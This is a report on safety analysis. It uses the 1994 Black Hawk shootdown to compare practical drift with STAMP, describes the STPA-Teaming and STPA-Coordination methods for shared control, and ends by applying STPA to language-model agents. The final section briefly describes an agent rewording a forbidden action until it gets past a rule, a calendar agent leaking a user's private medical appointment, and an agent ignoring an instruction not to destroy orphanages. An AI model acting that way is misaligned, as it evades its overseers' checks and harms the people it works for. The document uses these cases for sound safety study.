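At the group level, he explains why nobody on the AWACS stepped in. The crew was on its first day together and had done only one of its two required simulator sessions, with some members missing. The simulator had old maps and did not list Black Hawks as friendly aircraft. Commanders had sent two experienced instructors along to help the crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read and took a nap.

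Snook also blames diffuse responsibility, in which each person does less because others share the duty. The surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the lost helicopter symbol. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

The organisational account concerns how separate the Army's helicopters were from the Air Force's operations. The daily flying order listed times for other aircraft but only "as required" for the helicopters, because their schedules were uncertain. The accident board found that the AWACS controllers did not regard the helicopters as an integral part of the air operation.

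These accounts explain why particular people or groups made mistakes. Snook still needed to explain how an operation with so many precautions could run for three years without a major accident and then have every precaution fail at once.

### Practical drift and its four states

Snook's answer is practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His theory combines two dimensions. One is coupling, or how much one unit depends on what another is doing. The other is what guides people's actions, either the written rules or the needs of the task in front of them. Together they give four states, which Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, explains by number:

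| | People act by the rules | People act by the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Units tightly coupled** | **1.** Designers write rules for the worst case. Stable | **4.** Local practices meet a situation that needs coordination. Unstable |
| **Units loosely coupled** | **2.** People follow rules stricter than daily work requires. Unstable | **3.** People work in ways that suit their own conditions. Stable |

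The system moves through the states in order. Designers want to prevent every accident they can imagine and avoid blame for a missing rule, so they write procedures for the rare days when the units depend heavily on one another. On ordinary days, people find parts of the full procedure pointless and start leaving them out. This works, so they keep doing it and teach it to newcomers. When a day comes that the units do depend heavily on one another, the system fails. The organisation usually responds with stricter rules, and the cycle starts again. Snook reports that headquarters in Europe answered the shootdown with documents several inches thick.

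"Stable" here means only that nothing pushes people to change what they do. State 3 can be stable for years and still be dangerous, because the conditions that would expose the danger have not yet occurred.

The AWACS crews left helicopters with the enroute controller instead of handing them over to the zone controller. Helicopters usually stayed near the border and spent little time inside the zone, so handing them over on the way in and again on the way out probably seemed a waste of effort. The practice did little harm while the helicopters kept to the border and the fighters flew high above them. On 14 April, however, the Black Hawks went deep into the zone while the F-15s were searching it. The fighters needed a warning from the zone controller, but the helicopters had not been handed over and the controller had no warning to give.

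Under practical drift, people know about their own shortcuts but expect everyone else to follow the rules. The flying rules barred coalition aircraft from entering the zone before the fighters had searched it. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots. The exception was a formal decision rather than a shortcut, but it created the same kind of mismatch. The fighter pilots relied on the original rule and reasoned that anything already in the zone was probably hostile. Either arrangement could have worked if both sides had known about it.

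The theory of practical drift does not fit the operation's history perfectly, because there had been warnings that the units depended on one another. Joan Piper, whose daughter Laura died in the shootdown, cites testimony from helicopter pilots who had complained six months earlier that fighters were locking their radar onto the Black Hawks too often and that the two groups urgently needed to be able to talk to each other. The leader of an F-16 squadron had also made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedule, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them.

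Snook also built the theory of practical drift from this accident, so the accident can't serve as an independent test of it. In an honours thesis 14 years later, Bisbey found that the theory still lacked direct empirical research.

### Practical drift and Rasmussen's migration

Both theories describe people making small, sensible changes that add up to danger. Rasmussen measures the change against the boundary of safe performance, while Snook measures it against a written rule. In Rasmussen's theory, work can migrate toward the boundary without breaking any rule, as the maintenance schedules at Alaska Airlines did. Snook's practical drift requires a rule to depart from, though the new practice may be safe as long as the units stay loosely coupled.

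Rasmussen's and Snook's models also explain the timing of an accident differently. In Rasmussen's model, working practice keeps moving toward the limit of safe operation before an accident. In Snook's, practice may have stopped changing long before, and the accident happens on a day when the units need more from one another. A manager who looked only for recent changes in working practice could therefore miss the danger.

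*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) also separates practical drift from Vaughan's normalization of deviance, because practical drift begins with a rule that is inconvenient locally.

The safety researcher Peter Ladkin (2025) writes in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* that Snook made central use of Rasmussen's concept of migration without crediting him. The two ideas overlap considerably, since Rasmussen also thought that a shortcut's safety depends on what other people are doing. But Snook's two dimensions add a distinction between a change in practice and a change in how much that practice matters to others.

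Ladkin also calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" and says that Leveson shared his view. An earlier paper, *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* (Ladkin and Stuphorn, 2004), applied Why-Because Analysis to the accident board's executive summary and compared the result with Snook's. A flawed causal diagram would weaken Snook's explanation of this accident, but practical drift could still be a real process in other organisations.

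### The STAMP analysis

Leveson and colleagues start with the control structure, which runs from the Joint Chiefs of Staff through the US commander in Europe to the task force commander. Below him it splits into two branches. An Army centre ran the helicopters, while an air component ran the fighters and the AWACS and also had tactical control of the helicopters inside the zone. The branches joined only at the task force commander, so no nearby superior could settle a routine disagreement between an Army scheduler and an Air Force planner.

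At the level of the aircraft, the safety constraint was that nobody should fire weapons at friendly aircraft. Except perhaps for the identification system, all the equipment worked as intended. The analysts therefore go up the structure and ask at each level why the controllers did not enforce the constraint. Much of the answer is that their process models were wrong:

| Controller | Belief | Actual situation |
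|---|---|---|
| **F-15 pilots** | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | Two had entered about an hour before them |
| **Black Hawk pilots** | They could keep the same identification code inside the zone | The zone had its own code |
| **Enroute controller** | The helicopters would stay near the border | They were flying to Irbil |
| **Airborne Command Element** | The pilots would ask for guidance before engaging | They fired without asking |
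| **Task force commander** | Every fighter squadron received the helicopter schedule | The F-16 pilots had it, but the F-15 pilots did not |

Responsibilities also overlapped. The surveillance crew said they tracked aircraft south of the 36th parallel and that the other controllers handled everything north of it. The other controllers said surveillance was responsible for unknown aircraft anywhere. Air Force regulations made surveillance responsible for tracking unknown aircraft throughout the zone. The rules of engagement, which set out when pilots may use force, gave the Airborne Command Element the decision to engage an unidentified aircraft, but some pilots thought they could act alone against an imminent threat. One expert remarked that a Hind helicopter could threaten an F-15 only if the fighter were almost stationary in front of it.

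The commander's mistaken belief came from unrepresentative feedback. He often rode in the Black Hawks and thought the AWACS was following them properly. He was also an active F-16 pilot, and at F-16 briefings he saw the helicopter schedule in the daily orders. He assumed the F-15 pilots had it too, unaware that the F-16 squadron leader had obtained it on his own initiative. That initiative hid a difference between the squadrons that a formal check of what each received would have revealed.

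Even an attempt to keep information accurate could reduce safety. At his court-martial, the senior director said the crew had dropped the helicopter symbol from the screen because commanders on the ground could see the same display, and the crew did not want to show them a position that might be wrong. But the display was also inaccurate without the symbol, and the crew lost the last visual reminder that the helicopters were in the zone.

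Leveson and colleagues call it "asynchronous evolution" when one part of a control structure changes and related parts do not. The radios are one example. Another dates from September 1991, when the operation's mission changed and commanders reorganised the task force without updating its plan. They abolished the post responsible for coordinating the Army centre with the air component and did not replace it. No representative of the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months before the shootdown. Practical drift, by contrast, concerns changes in everyday practice, so it is less useful for explaining a commander's deliberate removal of a post.

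Leveson, who invented STAMP, and two colleagues did this analysis with hindsight. It shows that STAMP can organise the facts of a complicated accident, but not that an analyst using it in 1993 would have predicted this one. Leveson later expanded the analysis into a full chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*.

### Why nobody handed over the helicopters

Leveson and colleagues disagree with Snook most sharply about the handover. Snook attributes the lack of a formal handover to a broken computer terminal on the AWACS, which interfered with communication between the enroute and zone controllers, who would normally have sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not normally hand over helicopters even when seated as usual. A working terminal would therefore have made no difference to the formal handover.

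Leveson's explanation is better on this point because it also accounts for the days when nothing was broken. The seating may still have mattered, because two people sitting together might have chatted about what was in the area, and the zone controller might have learned about the Black Hawks that way. Leveson and colleagues accept that such talk may have been more common with the normal seating, but say nobody can assume it would have happened that day.

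Their explanation also fits practical drift better than Snook's own does, since his theory describes habits that develop because they save effort. However, Leveson and colleagues say that although the handover practice had probably changed over time, nobody had ever established a procedure for handing over helicopters. The crews were adapting rules meant for fixed-wing aircraft, so part of the problem was a gap in the written procedure rather than a departure from it.

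Snook attributes how quickly the pilots acted partly to defensive reactions that fighter pilots practise until they are automatic, but Leveson and colleagues treat this as one of several possible explanations. The pilots' explanations changed markedly within a week, when they faced possible charges of negligent homicide, so their accounts cannot establish why they acted so fast.

### Explanation and individual responsibility

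Critics can object that explanations like these spread the blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. One official counted more than 130 separate mistakes in the shootdown. If the photographs, radios, seating and commander's briefings all contributed, the two men who fired may seem almost incidental. *Fratricide*, an Army War College paper by Owskey (1996), takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "The Result of Undisciplined Aggressiveness".

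GAO found evidence that supports the objection. The flying rules required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, and the F-15 pilots had read those rules. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored orders from an Airborne Command Element to stop pursuing an Iraqi aircraft. The Airborne Command Element had determined that the aircraft was outside the zone and suspected a trap. The director of air operations then told the F-15 representative that the Airborne Command Element had final authority.

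The F-15 pilots also had no need to hurry. The mission director told GAO that they could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have crossed the 36th parallel. The task force commander thought rivalry with F-16 pilots was partly to blame. F-16s had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and two more were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s.

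The accident board left the duty to report out of its findings. Its senior legal adviser told GAO that the Airborne Command Element had known about the interception anyway, and that the operation had deteriorated so far that the board concentrated on command and control. In this case, then, attention to the system helped keep an individual breach out of the record. The omission may have mattered because the officer who investigated the pilots took no new testimony and relied on the board's interviews. GAO thought a fuller report could have influenced the disciplinary action, though it would not have changed the board's conclusion about the cause. GAO also found it hard to say whether a call to the Airborne Command Element would have prevented the shootdown.

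Accounts differ on whether the lead pilot broke the rules of engagement. The board's president wrote that the pilot had acted within them, while Leveson and colleagues say he should have waited for the Airborne Command Element's approval. The pilots' training may have contributed to the confusion. In 1993 the Secretary of the Air Force said that pre-mission briefings were enough preparation for peacekeeping flights, a view Eflein calls fatally inaccurate in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*.

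The Air Force investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him of dereliction of duty. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no adverse action. The Air Force charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but later dropped the charges. He and the lead pilot each received a letter of reprimand. In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least as long.

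Nobody was convicted over the deaths, partly because the legal reasoning reduced each man's share of the blame based on someone else's actions. The officer investigating the AWACS crew advised against negligent homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen. The officer who heard the wingman's case recommended dismissal because the lead pilot had probably announced the engagement before the wingman said "tally two". If so, the lead pilot had already released him from the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Snook's book and STAMP came years later, so neither influenced these decisions.

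A systems explanation does not have to excuse anyone. Leveson and colleagues list the pilots' omissions, including the missing report and the failure to make a second pass, before they ask why these occurred. Some of their findings reduce blame, since a pilot who has studied the wrong photographs and heard that no friendly helicopters are present is less culpable for mistaking one for an enemy. But that does not excuse a decision to fire without consulting the officer whose job was to authorise it. Practical drift could reduce the blame for that decision too if pilots commonly skipped the call, and the board's legal adviser suggested they might have. The recent reminder weakens this defence. GAO could not show that the wingman, who commanded the F-15 squadron, had attended the meeting where the reminder was given, but officials said the reminder was well known among the fighter crews.

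### What each analysis would have changed beforehand

Snook's individual account suggests better recognition training, using pictures of Black Hawks from above with their fuel tanks fitted, and a standard reply that could not be mistaken for a confirmation. His group account suggests training each AWACS crew together and making one named controller responsible for each aircraft. His organisational account implies that the helicopters' flight times should have been in the daily flying order, which every squadron read. Commanders added them within 24 hours of the shootdown.

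A supervisor could have addressed practical drift before the accident without writing new rules, by asking each unit which procedures it no longer followed and then asking the other units whether they were relying on those procedures. The handover and the exception for early helicopter flights would both have been worth checking. The supervisor could then have dropped any of these procedures that no other unit relied on. Bisbey similarly argues that organisations should not make teams' procedures depend on one another more than the work requires, because people will eventually stop making the extra effort.

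Leveson and colleagues would have had commanders monitor whether local changes exceeded safe limits and check that Army and Air Force equipment and procedures still matched. They would also have restored a formal link between the Army centre and the air component. These measures go further than correcting the pilots' training because they could also have prevented an accident that began with a different mistake.

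People in the operation had already asked for some of the necessary changes. The helicopter pilots wanted a way to talk to the fighters, but got suitable radios only after the shootdown. The task force commander had recognised that supervision of the F-15 pilots might be a problem, and had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff. The commander of the 17th Air Force told him that none could be spared, according to GAO, but the Air Force found one after the shootdown.

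## Gaps, overlaps and handovers when several controllers share a task

In the 1994 shootdown, either of two AWACS controllers could have told the fighter pilots about the helicopters, and neither did. A warning from one of them might have prevented the shootdown. Basic STPA examines each controller's actions one at a time, so an analyst can overlook a danger that exists only when two people's choices combine.

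Two of Leveson's doctoral students at MIT have extended STPA to handle tasks shared by several controllers. Johnson introduced STPA-Coordination in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), and Kopeikin (2024) introduced STPA-Teaming.

### Two controllers and four combinations

Suppose a friendly aircraft is approaching an air defence battery, and two officers can each warn the crew. Each can warn or stay silent, which gives four combinations. The crew gets a warning unless both stay silent.

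An analyst using basic STPA asks whether it is unsafe for officer A to withhold the warning. Because officer B is also responsible for warning the crew, the analyst may reasonably answer no, and then answer no for officer B for the same reason. The worksheet then has no entry for the case where neither officer warns the crew, which could lead the battery to shoot down the aircraft.

Acting can cause the same kind of problem. Two aircraft flying toward each other at the same height will miss if one pilot climbs and the other stays level, but they may collide if both climb.

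| Who acts | Two officers who can warn the crew | Two pilots who can climb |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **Only A** | Safe | Safe |
| **Only B** | Safe | Safe |
| **Both** | Safe | Unsafe |

A careful analyst can find all three unsafe combinations with basic STPA by including the other controller's choice in the context, as in "officer A does not warn the crew when officer B has not warned them". *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists conflicts and interactions between controllers among the causes STPA helps an analyst consider.

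*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example of basic STPA finding a problem caused by the interaction of two controllers. Software directing a fleet of drones proposes a course of action, and a human operator has to approve it. The unsafe control action is approving the plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. One explanation is that the software revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. Basic STPA can find this scenario, but it does not prompt the analyst to try every combination, so the analyst has to think of the other controller unaided.

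Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. If each of n controllers can give or withhold each of m control actions, the number of combinations is:

2^(n × m)

If each action can be given or withheld, two controllers with two actions each have 2^4 = 16 combinations, three with three actions each have 512, and five with four actions each have 1,048,576. For the five controllers, an analyst using basic STPA would ask only 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 questions about giving and withholding actions. None of these figures includes the outside conditions that make a combination safe or unsafe.

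Kopeikin and colleagues also consider timing, where one controller starts or ends an action before the other starts or ends a different one. This gives four possible orders, and four more if the controllers swap actions.

### How STPA-Teaming describes a group of controllers

STPA-Teaming begins with a vocabulary for how controllers relate to one another. Kopeikin and colleagues classify each relationship along seven structural dimensions:

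| Dimension | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| **Types of controller** | Two people, two machines, or a person and a machine |
| **Hierarchy** | One supervises the other, they are peers, or a mixture |
| **Behavioural intent** | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed |
| **Connectivity** | Global, local or disconnected |
| **Information exchange** | They send messages, observe each other, or can only predict what the other will do |
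| **Roles and responsibilities** | Prescribed, changing or improvised |
| **Developmental origins** | Their developers designed them together, or they first meet in the field |

These differences affect which dangers an analyst should expect. Engineers who design two collision-avoidance computers together can build in a rule about which aircraft climbs. If the computers were designed separately and first interact in flight, each may follow a sensible rule that conflicts with the other's.

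The framework also defines nine dynamics, which are ways that controllers work together or that their arrangement changes. The examples in this table are invented and involve two people operating several drones.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Lateral coordination** | Controllers at the same level adjust to each other | The operators agree whose drone will cross a valley first |
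| **Mutually closing control loops** | One controller supplies something another's control loop needs | One operator watches the video and tells the other where to steer |
| **Cognitive alignment** | The controllers' process models agree | Both operators know that drone 2 has a low battery |
| **Shared authority** | More than one controller may give the same control action | Either operator can order drone 2 home |
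| **Transfer of authority** | Authority passes from one controller to another | One operator hands drone 2 to the other |
| **Dynamic authority** | What a controller is allowed to do changes | An operator may override the software only in an emergency |
| **Dynamic hierarchy** | The question of who supervises whom gets a new answer | The junior operator takes charge when the senior one loses contact |
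| **Dynamic membership** | Controllers or the things they control join or leave | A third operator arrives with two more drones |
| **Dynamic connectivity** | Links between controllers appear or disappear | A hill blocks one operator's radio |

Kopeikin and colleagues used this framework to classify 101 interactions in aerospace systems, including drone light shows and aircraft flying in formation. Systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. The researchers warn that their sample does not represent all systems, but it shows that designers are trying to build machines that work together more like human teams.

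### Four problems of authority

The next part of STPA-Teaming identifies unsafe combinations of control actions. Kopeikin's procedure covers four kinds of problems with authority: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches.

A gap arises when nobody takes an action that the situation requires. If drone 2 has a low battery and either operator can order it home, each may leave the order to the other. In an overlap, both operators act and may send the drone to different landing sites.

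The timing of a handover can create a gap or an overlap in control. If one operator gives up control of a drone at 10:00:05 and the other takes it at 10:00:12, nobody controls the drone for seven seconds. If the second operator takes control at 10:00:02 instead, both control it for three seconds. The safer order depends on what they are handing over. An overlap may be less dangerous than a gap for a drone flying toward a hillside, but for a weapon it may be safer if nobody can fire during the handover.

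Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, describe a mismatch in which one agent has the authority to do something and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has the extra work of monitoring the other. In their example of an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically, some designs would require the pilot to check the displays often to keep the flight safe. A designer who counts only the tasks that the software takes over would miss this added monitoring.

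### Keeping the combinations manageable

Kopeikin's algorithm avoids listing every combination by using abstraction, which treats many detailed cases as one general case. It also automates part of the search.

A simplified version shows how much work abstraction can save. Two controllers with two actions each have 16 combinations. If the analyst first ignores who acts and asks only which actions the team gives, there are four cases:

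- The team gives neither action (1 combination).
- It gives only the first action (3 combinations, because either controller or both could give it).
- It gives only the second action (3 combinations).
- It gives both actions (3 × 3 = 9 combinations).

The analyst can judge each general case and break it down only where the details matter. Five controllers with four actions each give 2^4 = 16 general cases instead of more than a million combinations.

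Grouping cases by what the team does can hide unsafe overlaps. "The team gives a warning" covers one officer warning the crew and both doing so, which are equally safe. But "the team climbs" covers one pilot climbing, which is safe, and both climbing, which isn't. A useful abstraction must therefore track overlaps. If the analyst separates "nobody", "one controller" and "more than one", the five controllers have 3^4 = 81 general cases, which is still manageable.

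After listing the unsafe combinations, the analyst works out how each could come about, first considering what could go wrong inside each controller and then going through causes that involve the nine dynamics. For the drone with the low battery, a cause involving cognitive alignment could be that only one operator knows about the battery. A cause involving dynamic connectivity could be that both know, but the one who gave the order had lost the radio link. The analyst looks for faults in the feedback and in the delivery of commands much as in basic STPA.

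Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, a system that an earlier hazard analysis had covered, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. This is encouraging, but he was testing his own method, and a second analysis of the same system may well find something new whatever the method. A stronger test would give two teams the same documents and the same amount of time, with one using basic STPA and the other STPA-Teaming.

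### Johnson's nine elements of coordination

Johnson observed that when people or machines make decisions that depend on one another, safety depends partly on how well they coordinate, and that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on examining coordination. Johnson's STPA-Coordination adds steps in which the analyst asks how poor coordination could lead to unsafe control actions. To guide the analyst, it describes four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

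Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination is not the same as communication. The F-15 pilots of 1994 were communicating when the wingman answered "tally two", but they did not share an understanding of what he meant, and a better radio would not have helped with that.

Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to plans to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside other military and civil aircraft. He compared his results with an official hazard analysis and reports that his method gave additional insights into dangerous situations and how to prevent them. He also extended CAST, the STAMP-based method for investigating accidents, and applied it to a friendly fire accident involving a Patriot air defence missile in Iraq in 2003. He reports that this analysis improved on the official investigations in identifying influences on the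 accident and making recommendations.

Neither comparison shows how much the coordination steps contribute on their own. The official analysts were not using STPA, so some of Johnson's additional findings may have come from the basic method. Measuring the extension's effect would require comparing it with ordinary STPA on the same system.

### Air combat and satellites

Later work has applied STPA-Coordination to teams of people and autonomous machines. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used it for air combat in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*. Their 2024 study took the example of a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with and supports a crewed one. It needs enough independence to be useful in a fight, but the pilot must also be able to predict what it will do.

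The 2024 study was mainly about recording an analysis in standard engineering software so that an engineer can trace each loss scenario back to the control action and hazard behind it. Building the model took 54 hours. Pennington and colleagues noted that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system, as they do in basic STPA.

*Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) applied the method to an Air Force Research Laboratory project on autonomous satellites that work as a team. It derived 139 design constraints from a single relationship between a higher and a lower level of control. The method can therefore produce detailed requirements early in a design, though it is unclear from the total how many of them basic STPA would also have produced. *Model-Based Approach* (Shea) mapped the method's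 outputs to MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard, which should make them easier for a military programme to use.

Johnson co-authored both papers by Pennington and colleagues and supervised Matarazzo's thesis, so most of this evidence comes from people close to the method's inventor.

### The Norwegian drone operators

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) is an application from outside that group, by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. It analyses a five-day course that certifies people to operate the establishment's Valkyrie drones. Trainees spent a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator, and two and a half days flying.

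They controlled up to three drones at a time and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks to the drones and interpreted what they saw, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefing records.

The paper concentrates on two sessions held on 1 February 2024, before the final examination. Strong gusts interrupted one. The trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud, and the researchers analysed it in detail. The trainees followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines in both.

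Even so, the researchers found several weaknesses in coordination. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, especially when they were switching roles, and this delayed some tasks. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes came so fast that trainees missed information or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its radio link or ran low on battery, but trainees were unsure which sensor the software would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task.

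The drones behaved as their designers intended and the trainees followed what the course had taught them, but the trainees' process models lacked information they needed to predict the drones' behaviour. Stensrud and colleagues also found that hazards often involved several coordination elements at once. They proposed that the interface show each task's status and who has authority to give which commands, and they suggested training scenarios with an adversary who reacts.

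The study is weaker as a test of the method. It does not report how many trainees took part, and the detailed analysis covers one session on one day. The researchers used STPA-Coordination because they had already seen problems such as role confusion during the course, so the method may have organised what they knew more than it revealed new dangers.

Stensrud and colleagues also claim more than their data support. They write that the approach was more complete than ad hoc methods could be, but they did not have anyone analyse the same session with another method. They conclude that the resulting constraints and training "directly improved" the clarity of authority, among other things. However, they describe these changes as proposals in the results section, and they report no before-and-after measurements.

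### Choosing between the two extensions

The confusion over orders and suggestions shows how the methods differ. If drone 2 has a low battery while the two operators are switching roles, an analyst using STPA-Teaming would list the four combinations of each operator giving or withholding the order to return, mark "neither operator gives it" as unsafe, and look for causes. One cause might be that each operator thought the other now had the job.

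With STPA-Coordination, the analyst would examine the relationship between the operators and check whether each element of coordination was sound. When checking authority, for example, the analyst might notice that one operator could mistake an order for a suggestion. The analyst would then work out which unsafe control actions could follow, such as ordering the drone home too late.

Both methods identify the same danger here, but they probably miss different things. STPA-Teaming is better suited to finding combinations that nobody would think of, because it generates them whether or not they seem likely. STPA-Coordination covers fewer combinations systematically, but it draws attention to weaknesses, such as unclear authority, that can cause many different accidents. An analyst with enough time could use Johnson's elements to help explain the combinations that Kopeikin's procedure finds.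 Like basic STPA, neither extension covers a controller missing from the diagram.

No published trial described here compares the two extensions with each other, or compares either with basic STPA with equal time and expertise. The trials concern aircraft, drones, satellites and a missile system, where most control actions have a physical effect that an observer can check. None involved a headquarters staff or a group of language-model agents. When several staff officers work on the same document, a gap can be a doubt that each expected someone else to include, and the finished document may look complete without it.

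## Whether a language-model agent can be analysed as a controller

Engineers developed STPA for controllers such as interceptor software, pilots and drone operators. To use it on a headquarters pipeline, an analyst must first match the parts of a language-model agent to those of a controller. The match is close enough to begin an analysis, but how far the analysis gets depends largely on how tightly engineers have limited what the agent can do.

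### An agent's control loop

An agent works in rounds, and each tool result becomes input to the next round. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has separate tools for listing events, changing them and sending email.

| Part of the control loop | In a language-model agent | In the calendar agent |
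|---|---|---|
| **Process model** | The context (the text the model receives, including retrieved records and earlier steps), plus what the model learned in training | The listed events and the user's requests |
| **Decision rule** | The model with its prompt | The model, instructed to resolve clashes |
| **Control actions** | Tool calls, and instructions to other agents or people | Changing an event, sending an email |
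| **Feedback** | Tool results and replies | The updated list of events |
| **Controlled process** | Whatever the tools and instructions can change | The calendar, and what colleagues know about it |

In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works as designed. In STPA's wording, the agent sends a notification that gives the reason for a change when that reason is private, which can disclose personal information.

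The process model is harder to determine than the table suggests, because its two sources can disagree. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that names a basketball player's former team although it has access to newer information. An agent in a headquarters might make the same mistake about where a unit is based. An analyst can read the context to see what information the model had, but not which parts of it affected the output. The paper also describes an agent with orders to destroy a green building that disregards an earlier instruction not to destroy orphanages. An investigator would still find that instruction in the context.

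An analyst should also draw the controller as the model together with the software that assembles its context and carries out its tool calls, not as the model alone. Changing the commands available to a model, or the form in which feedback reaches it, can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats the model, its surrounding software, its environment and the people who delegate authority to it as one unit.

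Tetteh and colleagues set a precedent for treating a language model as a controller when they ran an STPA on their own tool. The dangers they found include unlogged calls to the model and rules that change between runs.

### Agents that only report

Many staff agents have no authority to issue commands. They summarise, match or check, and someone else acts on the result. An STPA analyst asks about the four types of unsafe control action only for commands, not for feedback. Whether the analyst labels an agent's report as a command or as feedback therefore determines which questions they ask about it.

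*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags possible bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations and can adjust the agent or withdraw it. The researchers put the agent inside the controlled process, so all the unsafe control actions belong to the overseers, such as withdrawing an inadequate agent too late. The agent's failure to raise a flag comes up only when the analyst works out the scenarios. The paper leaves AI controllers and interactions between several agents for later work.

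An analyst could instead treat the flag as a control action, because it starts an investigation. A missing flag is then an unsafe control action of the "withheld" type, and the analyst also has to consider false and late flags. This is usually the better choice for staff work. If an officer will probably act on a summary without opening the original reports, the summary directs the officer's attention much as a command would. The analyst can then list, as one unsafe control action, that the agent leaves out a source report's doubt about a building's use.

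STPA can handle this difficulty if the analyst labels reports by how people use them. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) applied it to language models that support analysis and decisions in safety-critical engineering, and found risks in how the models behaved and in how people worked with them. They proposed validation practices and training for engineers, but said researchers still needed to test whether these would work.

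### Orchestrators that rearrange the control structure

An STPA diagram normally shows one arrangement of controllers, but an orchestrator can create a new arrangement for each task by choosing which agents to call and what to tell them. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary business process, in which the designer usually fixes the order of the steps, who does them and when they end. In an agent workflow, a language model makes some of those choices as the work proceeds, and users may not see this happen. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, says that most practical deployments still use a single assistant or a hidden arrangement in which one agent delegates to others.

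Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define five levels of this freedom, ranging from a controller that follows fixed rules to one that creates new control arrangements and objectives while running. Using mathematical analysis, they find that greater freedom brings effects such as decision delays and switches between control strategies.

An analyst can handle an orchestrator with limited freedom by drawing every connection the software permits. In one test system in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the orchestrator can call only four named agents and cannot work on the files itself. If it calls each agent at most once, there are 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65 possible sequences, including the one with no calls. The analyst can cover these without 65 diagrams by treating each assignment as a control action and asking when it would be unsafe to withhold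 it, give it or give it late.

For example, an orchestrator might not send a set of coordinates to the agent that checks the register of protected sites, or might send them only after another agent has drafted the options. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* similarly argues that a correction matters only if it arrives before the unsafe state becomes persistent. STPA-Teaming's categories for changing membership and hierarchy can help the analyst find such cases.

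STPA needs adapting for an orchestrator that chooses from a fixed list. It fails for one that can create new agents, give them new tools and set new goals without limit, because no finite diagram can include every controller it might create. Engineers would have to restrict the orchestrator until they could diagram what it can do, since better analysis would not solve the problem.

### Decision rules that nobody can read

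The missile defence analysts asked the developers what made a radar track "active", and the developers could tell them the rules. The developers of a language model cannot state such rules for its behaviour. They can supply the prompt and the model's numerical weights, but neither lets an analyst work out what the model will do in a particular case.

Bellay and colleagues note that engineers can check a conventional agent by examining every combination of situation and action, but they cannot do this for an agent built on generative AI. A small change in the wording of an input can greatly change the output. An agent also reads its own earlier output, which gives mistakes more chances to develop. It may reject a forbidden action at first, then reword the same action over several rounds until one version gets past the rule. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes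 agents that repeat the same steps after they stop tracking the state of their environment. In STAMP's terms, feedback no longer corrects the agent's process model.

STPA's first three steps don't depend on how the controller makes decisions. For example, whether sending the wrong coordinates is unsafe depends on the context and the hazard. The problem comes in the fourth step. In one of Thomas's classes of scenario, the controller receives correct feedback but gives the unsafe command anyway. An analyst can sometimes rule this out for ordinary software by reading the code. For a language model, the analyst has to assume that it could happen with any control action the agent can take. Testing can show that such behaviour is rare, but only for inputs like those tested.

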